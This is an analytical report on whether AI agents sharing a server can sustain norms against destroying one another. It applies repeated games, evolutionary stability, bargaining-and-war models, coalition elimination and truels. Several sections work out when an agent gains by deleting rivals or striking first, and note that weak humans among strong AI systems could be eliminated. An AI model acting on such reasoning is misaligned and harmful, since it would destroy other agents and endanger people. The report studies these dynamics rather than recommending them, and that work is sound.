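# Can norms against destroying other agents sustain themselves among AI systems? Game theory, evolutionary models and experiments

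## What the question is and the terms it needs

A non-destruction norm is a shared pattern in which agents able to destroy one another refrain from doing so and expect the others to refrain too. Human rules against killing are similar, though police and courts usually enforce them. The question is whether AI systems that interact could sustain such a norm without an outside enforcer. The evidence comes from game theory, evolutionary biology, the behaviour of people and states, and experiments in which AI agents can attack each other.

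Most of the problem appears in a small case where four AI agents share one server. Each is a language-model agent, meaning a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a command line. Each works for a different owner and has administrator rights, so any of them could delete the other three, including their memories and every backup. Processor time is scarce, and a deleted agent's share goes to the remaining agents. Do the four leave each other alone, and if so, does that last as the owners update their agents, replace them and bring in new ones?

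This can go wrong even if none of the four is malicious. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents aligned with their own owners can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge. A milder version has already occurred in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents on a shared server that locked each other out when their tasks conflicted.

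### Destruction, harm and competition

Destruction means ending another agent's capacity to act, with no way for it to recover. Damage that someone can repair is harm, or disabling. On the shared server, an agent that gains a larger share of processor time by working faster is competing. An agent that locks a rival's account has disabled it, because an administrator can unlock the account. Deleting the rival's files also only disables it if a copy survives and somebody will restore it, but if no copy survives, the same command destroys it. Whether an act destroys an agent therefore depends partly on circumstances the attacker may not know about.

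Irreversibility matters because a destroyed agent can no longer retaliate, tell others who attacked it, or trade with the attacker. A disabled agent can do all three once it comes back, and the prospect of continued trade gives the attacker something to lose. Standard explanations of cooperation among self-interested parties rely on at least one of these responses, so they do not apply to destruction without changes. Once an agent has decided to attack, destroying its rival may also be safer than disabling it, since a disabled rival returns with a reason to retaliate.

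Agents can leave each other alone without having a norm against destroying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) treats norms as patterns of behavior sustained by shared expectations. It separates them from mere regularities such as brushing one's teeth, which people do whatever they expect of others. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, likewise holds that people's wish to conform depends on expecting everyone else to conform. If four agents on a server leave each other alone only because they lack permission to delete anything, their behavior does not show a norm. Because compliance depends on expectations, a norm can also end quickly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the sudden collapse of well-established patterns as poorly understood.

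### The conjecture and its opposite

The informal case for a norm that needs no enforcer is that by not destroying others, agents maintain an environment in which they do better themselves. This argument appears in the Axionic essays, a series on agency and AI alignment. *The Axionic Injunction* (McFadzean 2025, written with the language model ChatGPT 5.2) forbids irreversibly destroying another agent's "semantic phase", roughly the range of states in which it remains the same agent. It makes exceptions when the victim consents or when the destroyer would otherwise irreversibly lose its own phase. It permits competition, acquiring resources and strategic defence, but not destroying another agent for efficiency or dominance when the two could have coexisted.

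McFadzean calls the rule self-stabilising because, where destruction becomes routine, coordination fails and behaviour grows harder to predict, which harms the violator too. He asserts this without modelling it, and gives no payoffs, no population and no account of how much of the damage returns to the agent that caused it. The last omission matters because an agent can gain from a deletion that leaves the group worse off. Suppose one deletion in a group of a hundred agents gains the deleter 10 and does 20 of damage in total, spread evenly across the 99 survivors. The deleter's own share of the damage is only about 0.2. The same problem arises in the literature on human norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a norm's useful function does not explain why the norm exists, and that corruption can persist even when the harm it does brings a society to the brink of collapse.

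A later essay in the series, McFadzean's *Architectures for Semantic-Phase–Safe Agency* (2026), argues that destruction speeds the collapse by raising the risk to the survivors, which gives them an incentive to destroy pre-emptively. This is plausible, but if others may strike pre-emptively, each agent also has a first-strike advantage, a gain from attacking before the other side does. The danger that should have discouraged destruction then becomes a motive for it. McFadzean's proposed architecture doesn't rely on the agents' incentives alone. It blocks forbidden actions before they execute and suspends violators, which amounts to outside enforcement. Even then, he concedes, nothing short of omniscience could prevent a single undetectable act of destruction that yields all its benefit at once.

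*The Non-Harm Invariant* (2025), an earlier essay, argues instead that destroying another agent is incoherent, because an agent that denies agency to others who meet the same criteria undermines the category to which it belongs. Evidence about payoffs cannot settle that claim. The claim is also little help in predicting what happens on the server, where an agent that deleted its three neighbours would keep running even if its idea of itself were incoherent.

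The contrary conjecture is that an agent that eliminates its rivals gains what they had. Hawk–Dove, a standard model of animal conflict, assumes part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) presents a version in which an aggressive player takes the whole resource when it meets one that retreats, whereas two peaceable players split it. But the retreating player survives, so the model supports the conjecture only in part.

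### One game, played once and then repeatedly

To compare the conjectures, we need to specify what each agent gets from each course of action. Two of the agents, A and B, each choose every day between restraint and attack. For now, an attack only disables the victim. The attacker locks it out and uses its processor time for a day, and the victim returns the next morning. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

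| | B restrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by attacking whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if B shows restraint and 1 instead of 0 if B attacks. The same holds for B. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Yet both agents would prefer mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S: the temptation to attack alone (5 here), the reward for mutual restraint (3), the punishment for mutual attack (1) and the sucker's payoff for showing restraint when the other attacks (0).

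In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, so a player's choice in one round can affect what the other does in later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next round, which barely changes the mathematics. This second reading is often more natural for software that an owner may shut down at any time.

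When the game is repeated, agents can use a trigger strategy, in which they cooperate until someone violates the rule and punish from then on. John Nash described it for this game in the early 1950s. Suppose that both agents use it. An agent that always restrains earns 3 a day, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). An agent that attacks today earns 5 now and 1 on every later day, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2, or in general when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With δ at 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and attack 14. With δ at 0.3, attack is better, worth about 5.4 compared with 4.3 for restraint.

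So sufficiently patient agents can hold each other to restraint without anyone else's involvement. The calculation assumes that the victim survives to punish the attacker the next day, which deletion prevents. It also assumes that nobody knows when the game ends. If both agents know when the server will shut down, they will attack on the last day, so restraint on the day before brings no later benefit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so they attack from the first day.

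Even where restraint is an equilibrium, it is not the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under a result known as the folk theorem, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation, from none to all. Two agents that attack each other every day are also in equilibrium. Showing that restraint can be an equilibrium therefore does not show that agents will arrive at it.

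### From two agents to a population

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which behaviours with higher payoffs become more common through reproduction or imitation, without assuming that agents reason about those payoffs. Owners who copy whichever AI agent performs best would also make higher-payoff behaviours more common.

A population is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different behaviour cannot invade it. Residents must do better against one another than a newcomer does against them or, if those payoffs tie, better against the newcomer than newcomers do against each other. A Nash equilibrium requires only that residents do at least as well against one another as a newcomer does against them.

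Trigger strategies are vulnerable because strategies that never punish can earn the same payoff. If δ stays at 0.9 and everyone plays the trigger strategy, newcomers that always attack earn 14 against the residents, who earn 30 from one another, so the attackers die out. Newcomers that always restrain and never punish also earn 30, so nothing selects against them. Their share can drift upwards unnoticed, because nobody is attacking and both types behave alike. But an attacker earns 50 against an agent that never punishes. Once fewer than five in nine agents are ready to punish, a rare attacker earns more than the residents do, and attackers spread.

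The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that every strategy in the repeated game has neutral newcomers of this sort, so none is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense if newcomers can use any strategy. Weaker definitions, which require only that a small group of newcomers fail to drive the residents extinct, allow both stable cooperation and stable defection.

### What "self-stabilising" can mean

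A norm is self-stabilising if the agents' incentives, or selection among the agents, keep it in place without an outside enforcer. People can use the term in quite different senses, and proving that a norm is self-stabilising in one sense does not prove that it is in the others.

They may mean that no agent gains by deviating, which is the Nash condition. This condition suits a fixed set of agents, such as the original four on the server, but doesn't cover what happens when a fifth arrives and behaves differently.

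They may mean that the norm is evolutionarily stable, so rare mutants die out. A mutant is an agent that behaves differently from the rest, and on the server it could come from a new model version or an altered instruction. The norm passes this test if a very large population returns to its earlier state after one small batch of mutants is introduced.

Or they may mean that the norm survives constant mutation in a finite population, where chance also plays a part. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as mutations become ever rarer. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* credits this concept to Foster and Young. The order of the calculation matters. As *Interactive Alignment* (2026) sets out, one first works out how the population divides its time in the long run, with a fixed population size and a mutation rate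 above zero, and only then lets the mutation rate shrink towards zero.

The last two tests can give different results. A state may resist every small invasion and still be overturned by a rare sequence of mutations. One mutation can make it easier for another to spread, as when a population drifts away from punishing and attackers then arrive. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, derived both kinds of stability as different limits of one finite-population model and found that their predictions can conflict even when the population is large. Survival under constant mutation is probably the more relevant test for AI agents that owners keep replacing. *Interactive Alignment* suggests it may be the better model of how agent populations evolve over the medium run.

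### What each kind of evidence can show

Game theory can establish whether restraint is possible given stated payoffs, patience and information, but it is much less able to predict which of several equilibria agents will reach. Evolutionary models help with that, but their results depend on which behaviours the modeller includes. Two sets of simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show how much this choice can matter. In 1992 they included only strategies that respond to the other player's last move. When the starting strategies included one close to tit for tat (copy the other's last move), a more forgiving version took over. In 1993 they also let strategies respond to their own last move. Steady cooperation emerged in 90% of the runs, but in more than nine-tenths of those the dominant strategy was a different one, which repeats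 a move after a good payoff and changes it after a poor one.

Experiments with people and the historical record of states involve real decision-makers with something to lose, and in the case of states the destruction was sometimes real. These findings are hard to apply to AI systems because people have reputations, courts and colleagues who remember them, and Anthropic notes that AI agents do not yet have an equivalent. Programs that learn or evolve can show whether restraint arises without anyone programming it in, but only in simulated worlds whose designers chose what an agent gains and loses by destroying another.

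Language-model agents most closely resemble the AI systems this report is about. However, many of the experiments use several copies of one model, and Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than that, though less than people do. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such tests match real deployments. Until those studies exist, a truce that holds for a few hours is good evidence that the models can reach one, but rather weak evidence that it would survive a year of model updates and new agents joining.

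## Two agents: deterrence when the victim cannot retaliate

Restraint benefited both A and B because the victim of an attack could return the next morning and punish the attacker. Deletion removes the only agent with a reason to punish. It can also make patience, which normally protects cooperation, a reason to attack.

### Where the trigger strategy breaks down

When a disabled victim could return and punish, the trigger strategy made restraint at least as good as attack if

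δ(T − P) ≥ T − R,

where T is the payoff for attacking alone, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual attack. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold was 0.5. A harsher punishment lowers it. If P were −3, a discount factor of 0.25 would be enough.

Now suppose the attack deletes B. B can no longer hold A to P, so A instead earns a lone survivor's payoff, V. The condition becomes δ(T − V) ≥ T − R. If V is at least as large as R, no discount factor below 1 satisfies it, so no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. If V is smaller than R, deleting B lowers A's later payoffs, and patience helps again. With V = 2, for example, the threshold for δ is 2/3.

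The outcome therefore depends largely on whether an agent does better alone or beside a peaceful neighbour. On the shared server, the survivor gets the victim's processor time, so V is probably larger than R unless the victim also supplied something useful. But this version makes destruction too easy, because the attack always works and the attacker gives up nothing to carry it out.

### A fight for the whole server

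Suppose instead that each agent produces 4 a day and spends 1 of that on defence, such as monitoring its files for tampering, which leaves it 3. If either attacks, both stop work for the day and lose 2 each in the fight. Each wins with probability 1/2. The winner deletes the loser, which earns nothing from then on, and takes over its share of the server. From the next day, the winner earns 8 a day and needs no defence.

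Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each agent. Attacking today is worth −2 + 4δ/(1 − δ), where the 4 is the expected daily payoff from a one-half chance of 8 a day.

| δ | Lasting restraint | Attacking today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 394 |

Restraint and attack have equal value at δ = 5/6. Restraint is better below that and attack is better above it, which is the reverse of the ordinary repeated game. The losses from the fight all come today and the benefits come later, so more patient agents have more reason to attack.

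An agent attacks so that it can stop spending on defence. A fight leaves each agent with an average of 4 a day, the same as it produces in peace, but in peace it keeps only 3 after defence spending. If defence required no spending, peace would also be worth 4 a day and attacking would not be worthwhile at any discount factor. More generally, if each agent produces y a day and spends e of it on defence, and each side loses c in a fight on top of the day's output, attacking is worthwhile when δ > 1 − e/(y + c). Doubling defence spending from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 5/6 to 2/3 if the odds of winning stay the same, so attacking becomes worthwhile for less patient agents too.

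The calculation treats an even chance of 8 a day or extinction as equivalent to a guaranteed 4 a day. An agent that put extra weight on its own survival would attack only if the odds or the payoff were better.

Economists have studied this reversal in models of war and litigation. Garfinkel and Skaperdas made the argument explicit in 2000, in a model with a fixed number of periods. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) gives a version with no fixed end. Two adversaries dispute a prize in every period, and both must pay for arms whether or not they fight. They can divide the prize peacefully, with side payments, but only one period at a time, because they cannot make a binding long-term agreement about arms. A fight destroys part of that period's prize and removes the loser for good.

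In this model, fighting is the equilibrium outcome when δ > L/(E + L), where L is what one period of fighting destroys and E is the two sides' combined spending on arms per period. The same formula fits the server example. A day of fighting lowers each agent's payoff from 3 to −2, so L is 10. The agents together spend 2 a day on defence, so E is 2 and the threshold is 10/12, which is again 5/6.

McBride and Skaperdas find the same effect when the adversaries choose how much to spend on arms, and their earlier work extended it to cases where a side drops out only after losing several small conflicts rather than a single decisive battle. The version they published in 2014 under the same title also includes a laboratory test in which people chose conflict more often as the future became more important.

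Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a similar trade-off between states. If both are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend deterring each other. He cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work, but he worried that paying for it indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States was therefore obliged to start a war at the best moment.

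### Why the agents cannot simply agree to disarm

At δ = 0.9, the armed peace is worth 30 to each agent, which is less than the 34 each would get from a fight or the 40 each would get if both dropped their defences and left each other alone. But an undefended agent is easy to delete. If an attack on one always succeeds, the attacker gets 70 and the victim cannot retaliate. McBride and Skaperdas point out that threats of future punishment cannot sustain disarmament when the loser of a fight is unable to carry them out.

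Powell argues that a problem of this kind underlies every war that isn't explained by the two sides' ignorance about each other. Fighting wastes resources, so there is always some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Even if they can't divide what they are fighting over, they could draw lots with the same odds as the fight, without wasting resources. The two agents could toss a coin for the server, for example. But the loser would then have to let the winner delete it, and it has every reason to refuse as long as it can still fight.

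He calls this a commitment problem and shows that it becomes severe when power is about to shift quickly. Suppose A will move to a more capable model next week, which will cut B's chance of winning a fight from 1/2 to 1/4. A would like to give B enough to prevent an attack, but the most it can hand over this week is this week's output. It can promise more for later weeks, but B knows that once A has upgraded, it will not accept less than it could get by fighting. B will attack now if that is worth more to it than everything A can credibly offer.

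Powell's condition for this to happen, when power is shifting towards side 1, is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > K − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the two sides can secure by fighting at time t, and K is the total value to be divided, now and later. The left-hand side measures the shift in power, and the right-hand side is what the two sides would save by not fighting. If both sides are very patient, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the probability of winning and d is the fraction of all future output that a fight destroys. In the example Δ is 0.25, so B attacks unless a fight would destroy at least a fifth of all future output.

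A first-strike advantage creates the same problem with much less warning. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), discussing Powell's argument, write that a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose a side wins with probability p + f when it attacks first and p − f when its opponent does, and fighting destroys a share d of what they are dividing. If 2f(1 − d) > d, patient sides cannot find a division that both prefer to striking first. When striking first raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%, peace requires that fighting destroy at least a third of the total. A deletion command takes effect almost at once, so the first agent to issue one might win nearly every time, which would raise the required loss to about half.

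Concessions can also shift power. One of Powell's examples is the Golan Heights, which are valuable in themselves and also help the state that holds them win the next war. James Fearon showed in 1996 that two sides never fight over such things if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, since the stronger side can take what it wants in small steps. Fighting can break out when one concession makes the odds jump. Powell finds that the jump must be fairly large to cause fighting if the weaker side makes the demands and fighting destroys a fixed share of resources. On the server, an agent can probably give up a little processor time safely, but it might not be safe to give up the only administrator password.

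These arguments are stronger for destruction than for most wars. Deleting a rival solves the winner's problem, at least if there is only one rival. A defeated state usually survives and may recover, so it isn't obvious that fighting a war solves the problem.

### What makes restraint pay again

At δ = 0.9, attack is worth 34 and restraint 30. A fairly small risk to the attacker would close that gap.

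One such risk is that the victim returns. Suppose that after any fight there is a chance s that somebody restores the loser, for instance from a backup, and that the two then remain hostile forever and earn 1 a day each. Attacking is now worth 34 − 27s, which is no better than restraint once s reaches 4/27, or about 0.15. More patient agents have more to gain from winning, so deterring them takes a larger chance of restoration, but one in three is always enough.

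The required s depends on this hostility. If the restored loser and the winner went straight back to their old peace at 3 a day, s would have to be about 0.44. *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2015) makes a related point about civil wars. Its model assumes that defeat cripples the loser for good. The paper notes that if the loser could start fighting again, the winner might still have to spend on arms, and avoiding that spending is the reason to fight.

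Retaliation can deter an attack even if the victim never returns, provided the victim arranged it beforehand. If the arrangement has a probability r of destroying a victorious attacker before it can benefit from winning, attacking is worth −2 + 36(1 − r), and r need only be 1/9 to deter it. But the attacker has to know about the arrangement and believe it will work, and a threat that depends on a deleted agent choosing revenge is not very believable.

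Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike are the familiar example. *Conflicts that leave something to chance*, which models crises between nuclear-armed states, notes that these states mostly remain at peace but still build up conventional forces and sometimes manoeuvre aggressively. By analogy, two AI agents could deter each other from attempting deletion but still lock each other out.

Increasing the one-time loss from a fight deters some agents, but not sufficiently patient ones. If each side lost 14 instead of 2, the discount factor above which attacking is worthwhile would rise from 5/6 to about 0.94. Lasting damage is a more effective deterrent. If the fight permanently destroyed a quarter of the server's capacity, the winner would earn 6 a day. An even chance of winning would then be worth 3 a day, and attacking would not be worthwhile at any discount factor. As Powell's comparison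 implies, a quarter is also the share of output that the two agents spend on defence. A defender's advantage can have the same effect. If whoever starts a fight wins it only three times in eight, the attacker's expected income afterwards is again 3 a day, and neither agent gains by starting one.

The attacker may also need something that only the victim can provide. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that dispute a resource over two periods. Each decides how much to spend on arms, and then they either divide the resource or fight over it. The winner of a war takes whatever the war leaves intact and does not need arms in the second period. But war ends trade, so the winner loses access to the other country's product, which it cannot make itself even after conquering that country.

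That loss matters less the more easily one product can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the model, trade between two countries with equal resources multiplies what each can consume by 2^(1/(σ − 1)). When σ is 2, trade doubles consumption. Each country then consumes as much as it would if it owned both countries' resources but had only its own product to consume, so conquest would gain it only an end to arms spending. When σ is 11, trade adds only about 7%, and a country that owned all the resources would consume nearly twice as much as it would by trading.

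Garfinkel and Syropoulos call peace stable if both countries prefer it to war and neither gains by breaking it. When war is destructive enough, peace is stable even if the gains from trade are small. When war is only moderately destructive, large gains from trade can be enough to make peace stable, and sometimes neither side arms. If the countries' products are too similar for that, the only possible peace is an armed one, and it is stable only if the countries differ enough in size. Countries of similar size tend to spend more on arms, so each has more to save by eliminating the other.

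In the server example, trade worth 0.4 a day to each agent is enough to deter attack at δ = 0.9. Trade worth 1 a day, the same amount each agent spends on defence, deters attack however patient the agents are. This result is these models' most direct support for McFadzean's conjecture that an agent benefits from leaving others alive. It holds only if destroying the victim also ends the benefits of trading with it.

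In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021), a declining power can attack a rising one before the balance shifts further, and the winner captures the whole market between them. More trade then makes winning more valuable, and the rising power can sometimes keep the peace by leaving trade barriers in place. An AI agent that could copy its rival's tools and customer list before deleting it would be closer to this case than to a tailor who attacks his only baker. The 2015 civil-war model differs from both cases because the two groups trade with the outside world, and the winner can continue to do so.

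### When each fears the other will strike first

These conditions all make restraint possible, but none of them rules out attack. In the 2015 model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos, open conflict is always an equilibrium, because either side can start a fight alone and a side that expects one does best to arm for it. Where peace requires heavy spending on arms, both sides may even be better off fighting. Conflict is also always an equilibrium in the server game. If B is going to attack today, A will be in a fight whatever it does, so it gains nothing from restraint. Whether the agents leave each other alone therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

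In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how such expectations can produce a war that neither side wants. He called the mechanism the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A may not want to delete B, but it suspects that B might attack out of fear of A, and B has the same suspicion about A. Each then has a reason to strike first, and that reason gets stronger when it knows the other has one too.

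*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models this idea. In each period, two groups choose between peace and attack. If both choose peace, each receives π and the game continues. If either attacks, the game ends and each group receives a final payoff that stands for everything that follows: F for launching a surprise attack, S for suffering one, and W if both attack at once, where F > W > S.

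If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as F is no larger than π/(1 − δ), the value of permanent peace. How badly the victim fares is irrelevant, since in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects to become one. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then let each group see the value of peace with a small private error. A group that thinks peace is only just worthwhile now has to allow for the possibility that the other's estimate is slightly lower and that it will attack. That makes the first group more cautious, which gives the second more reason to worry, and so on. The effect doesn't vanish as the errors become tiny. When the two groups are equally strong, peace survives only if

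[F − π/(1 − δ)] + [W − S] < 0.

The first bracket is the predatory motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent. The second is the preemptive motive, the gain from attacking an opponent that is also attacking. Equivalently, the condition requires that a group would still choose peace if it thought its opponent had a 50% chance of attacking.

Suppose permanent peace is worth 30, a surprise attack 26 and a simultaneous attack 8. Neither agent gains by attacking a peaceful one. If the victim of a surprise attack comes back and salvages 5, the sum is (26 − 30) + (8 − 5) = −1 and peace survives. If the attack destroys the victim, S is 0, the sum becomes (26 − 30) + (8 − 0) = 4, and immediate conflict is the only outcome that survives small errors. The temptation to attack is the same in both cases, so peace fails only because irreversible destruction makes waiting more dangerous.

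This also complicates the usual case for deterrence through stronger weapons. When both groups know exactly what peace is worth, more weapons on both sides always help keep the peace, because they make war worse for the attacker. When each group estimates that value with a private error, more weapons also strengthen the motive to preempt, because they make being attacked worse. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that very destructive weapons, such as nuclear bombs, will typically deter, while intermediate ones, such as semi-automatic rifles, may be destabilising. Deletion may combine a strong motive to preempt with weak deterrence, because it is as final for the victim as any weapon could be but need not harm the attacker much.

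Protecting potential victims can reduce the fear of waiting rather than striking first. In the model, if both groups know what peace is worth, the prospect of outside intervention that comes too late to prevent war makes peace harder to sustain, because it shortens the conflict that would have deterred an attacker. If each group judges the value of peace with some private error, the same prospect may help, because a group that expects rescue has less need to strike first. *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), the published version, reports the same result. A peace that depends on a peacekeeper is not self-stabilising, because the peacekeeper is an outside enforcer. An agent that arranged its own restoration could reduce the fear of waiting without a peacekeeper, as long as its rival knew about the arrangement.

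## Three or more agents: when rivals keep each other alive

With only two agents, a successful deletion leaves nobody to respond to it. A third agent can make deletion less attractive even if it has no wish to punish anyone. Suppose A and B could delete C by working together. The weaker of the two would then be alone with the stronger, having lost the only other agent that could have helped it resist. It may therefore prefer to leave C alive, however little it cares about C.

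### Why the weaker partner refuses

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this situation in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), with ruling groups such as military juntas in mind. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the total power can permanently eliminate everyone else, and the survivors share the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power. The survivors can then form new coalitions and eliminate more members, because no promise to stop is binding. Each member works out where the eliminations will end before joining a coalition.

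Suppose three agents on the server have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two outweigh the third.

| Coalition | First victim | Next victim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 4 |

The weaker partner would keep its larger share of the server only until the stronger one turned on it. All three agents can foresee this, so no coalition forms and all three survive. The peace depends on their distrust of each other, since none of them objects to destroying others and none has threatened to punish an attacker.

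If an agent with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22 and the newcomer has just under half. None of the others will help it eliminate a rival, because the newcomer would then be stronger than the other two combined. But agents 3, 4 and 5 have a combined power of 12, which is enough to eliminate the newcomer. They do so because this restores their old balance, in which none of them has to fear the others. Agent 3's share of the server rises from about 14% to 25%.

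A weak newcomer can also destabilize the group. If an agent with power 2 joins agents 3, 4 and 5, then agents 2, 3 and 4 together outweigh agent 5. Those three would be stable without agent 5, since any two outweigh the third. Agents 3 and 4 could instead side with agent 5 against the newcomer, but they would get smaller shares. The model therefore predicts that agent 5, the strongest of the original three, will be eliminated.

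Some groups of four are safe. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of agents with powers 20, 11, 7 and 3. If any of the three smaller agents disappeared, agent 20 would outweigh the rest, so none of them will help it eliminate another. The three could eliminate agent 20 together, but agent 11 would then outweigh agents 7 and 3, so those two refuse.

Four agents of roughly equal power are not safe. If their powers are 10, 11, 12 and 13, the three weakest can eliminate the strongest and then balance each other. By the same reasoning, seven roughly equal agents would be safe, because a majority takes at least four, and no group of four, five or six could hold together afterwards. This restraint sustains itself only while the group stays fixed. On a server where owners keep adding and upgrading agents, each change can create a new coalition that can safely eliminate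 the others.

### The three-person duel

In a three-person duel, or truel, each agent can eliminate another without the allies it would need in the coalition model. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces the problem to a puzzle that Clark Kinnaird published in 1946, in which the contestants shoot at each other's balloons. In a common version, A hits with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3, and C never misses. They take turns in that order, firing one shot per turn, until only one is left. Each wants to be the survivor, and A is allowed to miss on purpose.

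If A hits B, C will shoot A next. If A hits C, B gets the first shot at A. If A shoots first in a duel with B, its chance of winning is p = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)p, so p = 3/7. If B shoots first, A must survive that shot, so its chance falls to 1/7.

If A misses, B will aim at C, because C would otherwise shoot B. B hits with probability 2/3, and A then starts a duel against B with a 3/7 chance of winning. If B misses, C shoots B, the more dangerous of its two opponents, and A has one shot at C before C shoots back. A's chance of winning is therefore

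(2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63,

or about 40%. Aiming at C would give A about 31%, and aiming at B about 26%. If A misses on purpose, B wins with probability 24/63 and C with probability 14/63, so the best shot has the worst chance.

A holds its fire only until one of its rivals is gone, so this restraint delays destruction without preventing it. The result also depends on the rules. *Three Way Duel History* lists turn order, deliberate misses, repeated shots and each player's objective as features that can change it. Archetti (2011) describes a version in which the next shooter is chosen at random and the weakest player can still be the most likely to survive. If everyone aims at the stronger opponent, hit rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give the weakest player about a 45% chance of winning. But with the original hit rates of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the strongest player has the best chance of winning,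 at 3/8, and the weakest has a 7/24 chance.

If all three players wanted only to survive, they could keep missing on purpose. Polborn and Polborn point out that even when players gain from eliminating each other, a truel among good shots is relatively stable, because whoever removes one opponent becomes a target for the other. This is probably closer than the coalition model to the case of four agents with administrator rights, since any of them can delete another without help. But the protection depends on each agent being able to delete only one other at a time. If an agent could delete all three others with one command, none would be left to retaliate.

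### States that others need

Balance-of-power theory holds that states preserve their independence by siding against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modeled this idea as a game in which states cannot make binding agreements. He distinguished stability from peace, so a system can be stable even if its members fight. Systems of two to five states could be stable even when one state's gain was always another's loss, and conflict of interest helped make them stable. In one sense, three was the most stable number of states.

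A victim can survive because its attackers cannot stop each other from taking too much. Suppose three agents have 5, 4 and 3 units of power, in the form of resources that others can seize, and the two stronger agents attack the weakest. The victim uses its resources to fight one attacker, while the other seizes resources unopposed. An attacker that got more than half of the total could conquer everyone, so its ally has to change sides before that happens. The victim loses resources but survives.

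The victim can do better by first giving one attacker just enough to bring it to exactly half of the total, an observation Wagner credits to Robert Powell and Emerson Niou. Here agent 3 would give one unit to agent 5, making the distribution 6, 4 and 2. The strongest agent is then evenly matched with the other two combined, so neither side can overpower the other. If the strongest agent took even one more unit from either of them, it would have a majority, so each of the weaker two has a reason to defend the other. This works only if the transfer is complete before the other attacker can respond.

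*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) develops this reasoning by assuming that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive, and that they consider what each conflict or alliance will lead to. Stability can then mean that no state is in danger of being eliminated, or that none is in danger of losing resources. The transfer from 5, 4 and 3 to 6, 4 and 2 shows how all the members of a group can be safe from elimination even though one of them loses resources.

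They also distinguish between essential and inessential states. An essential state can make some losing coalition win by joining it, so the others have a reason to keep it alive. An inessential state can never do this, so the others can eliminate it safely. In the group with powers 20, 11, 7 and 3, the weakest agent is essential, because agents 11 and 7 need it to outweigh agent 20. In a group with powers 17, 13, 9 and 3, the weakest agent has the same power but is inessential, because any two of the stronger agents already have a majority and no single one can reach a majority with only the weakest agent's help. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the three stronger agents eliminate agent 3 and then leave each other alone. Weak humans among strong AI systems could face the same problem.

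Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, later modelled the sequence of moves explicitly, without anyone to enforce agreements. They concluded that a balance of power preserves every state in at least one world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics because it is so abstract. Polborn and Polborn point out that stability in this model requires one state to hold exactly half of the resources. The result shows that states can survive without an enforcer, but not that the balance is easy to reach or that historical states survived because of it.

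### When wealth is power

In *Pillage and property* (2006), the economist James Jordan studied a model in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one, always successfully and without losing anything. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth, so every robbery makes the robbers stronger.

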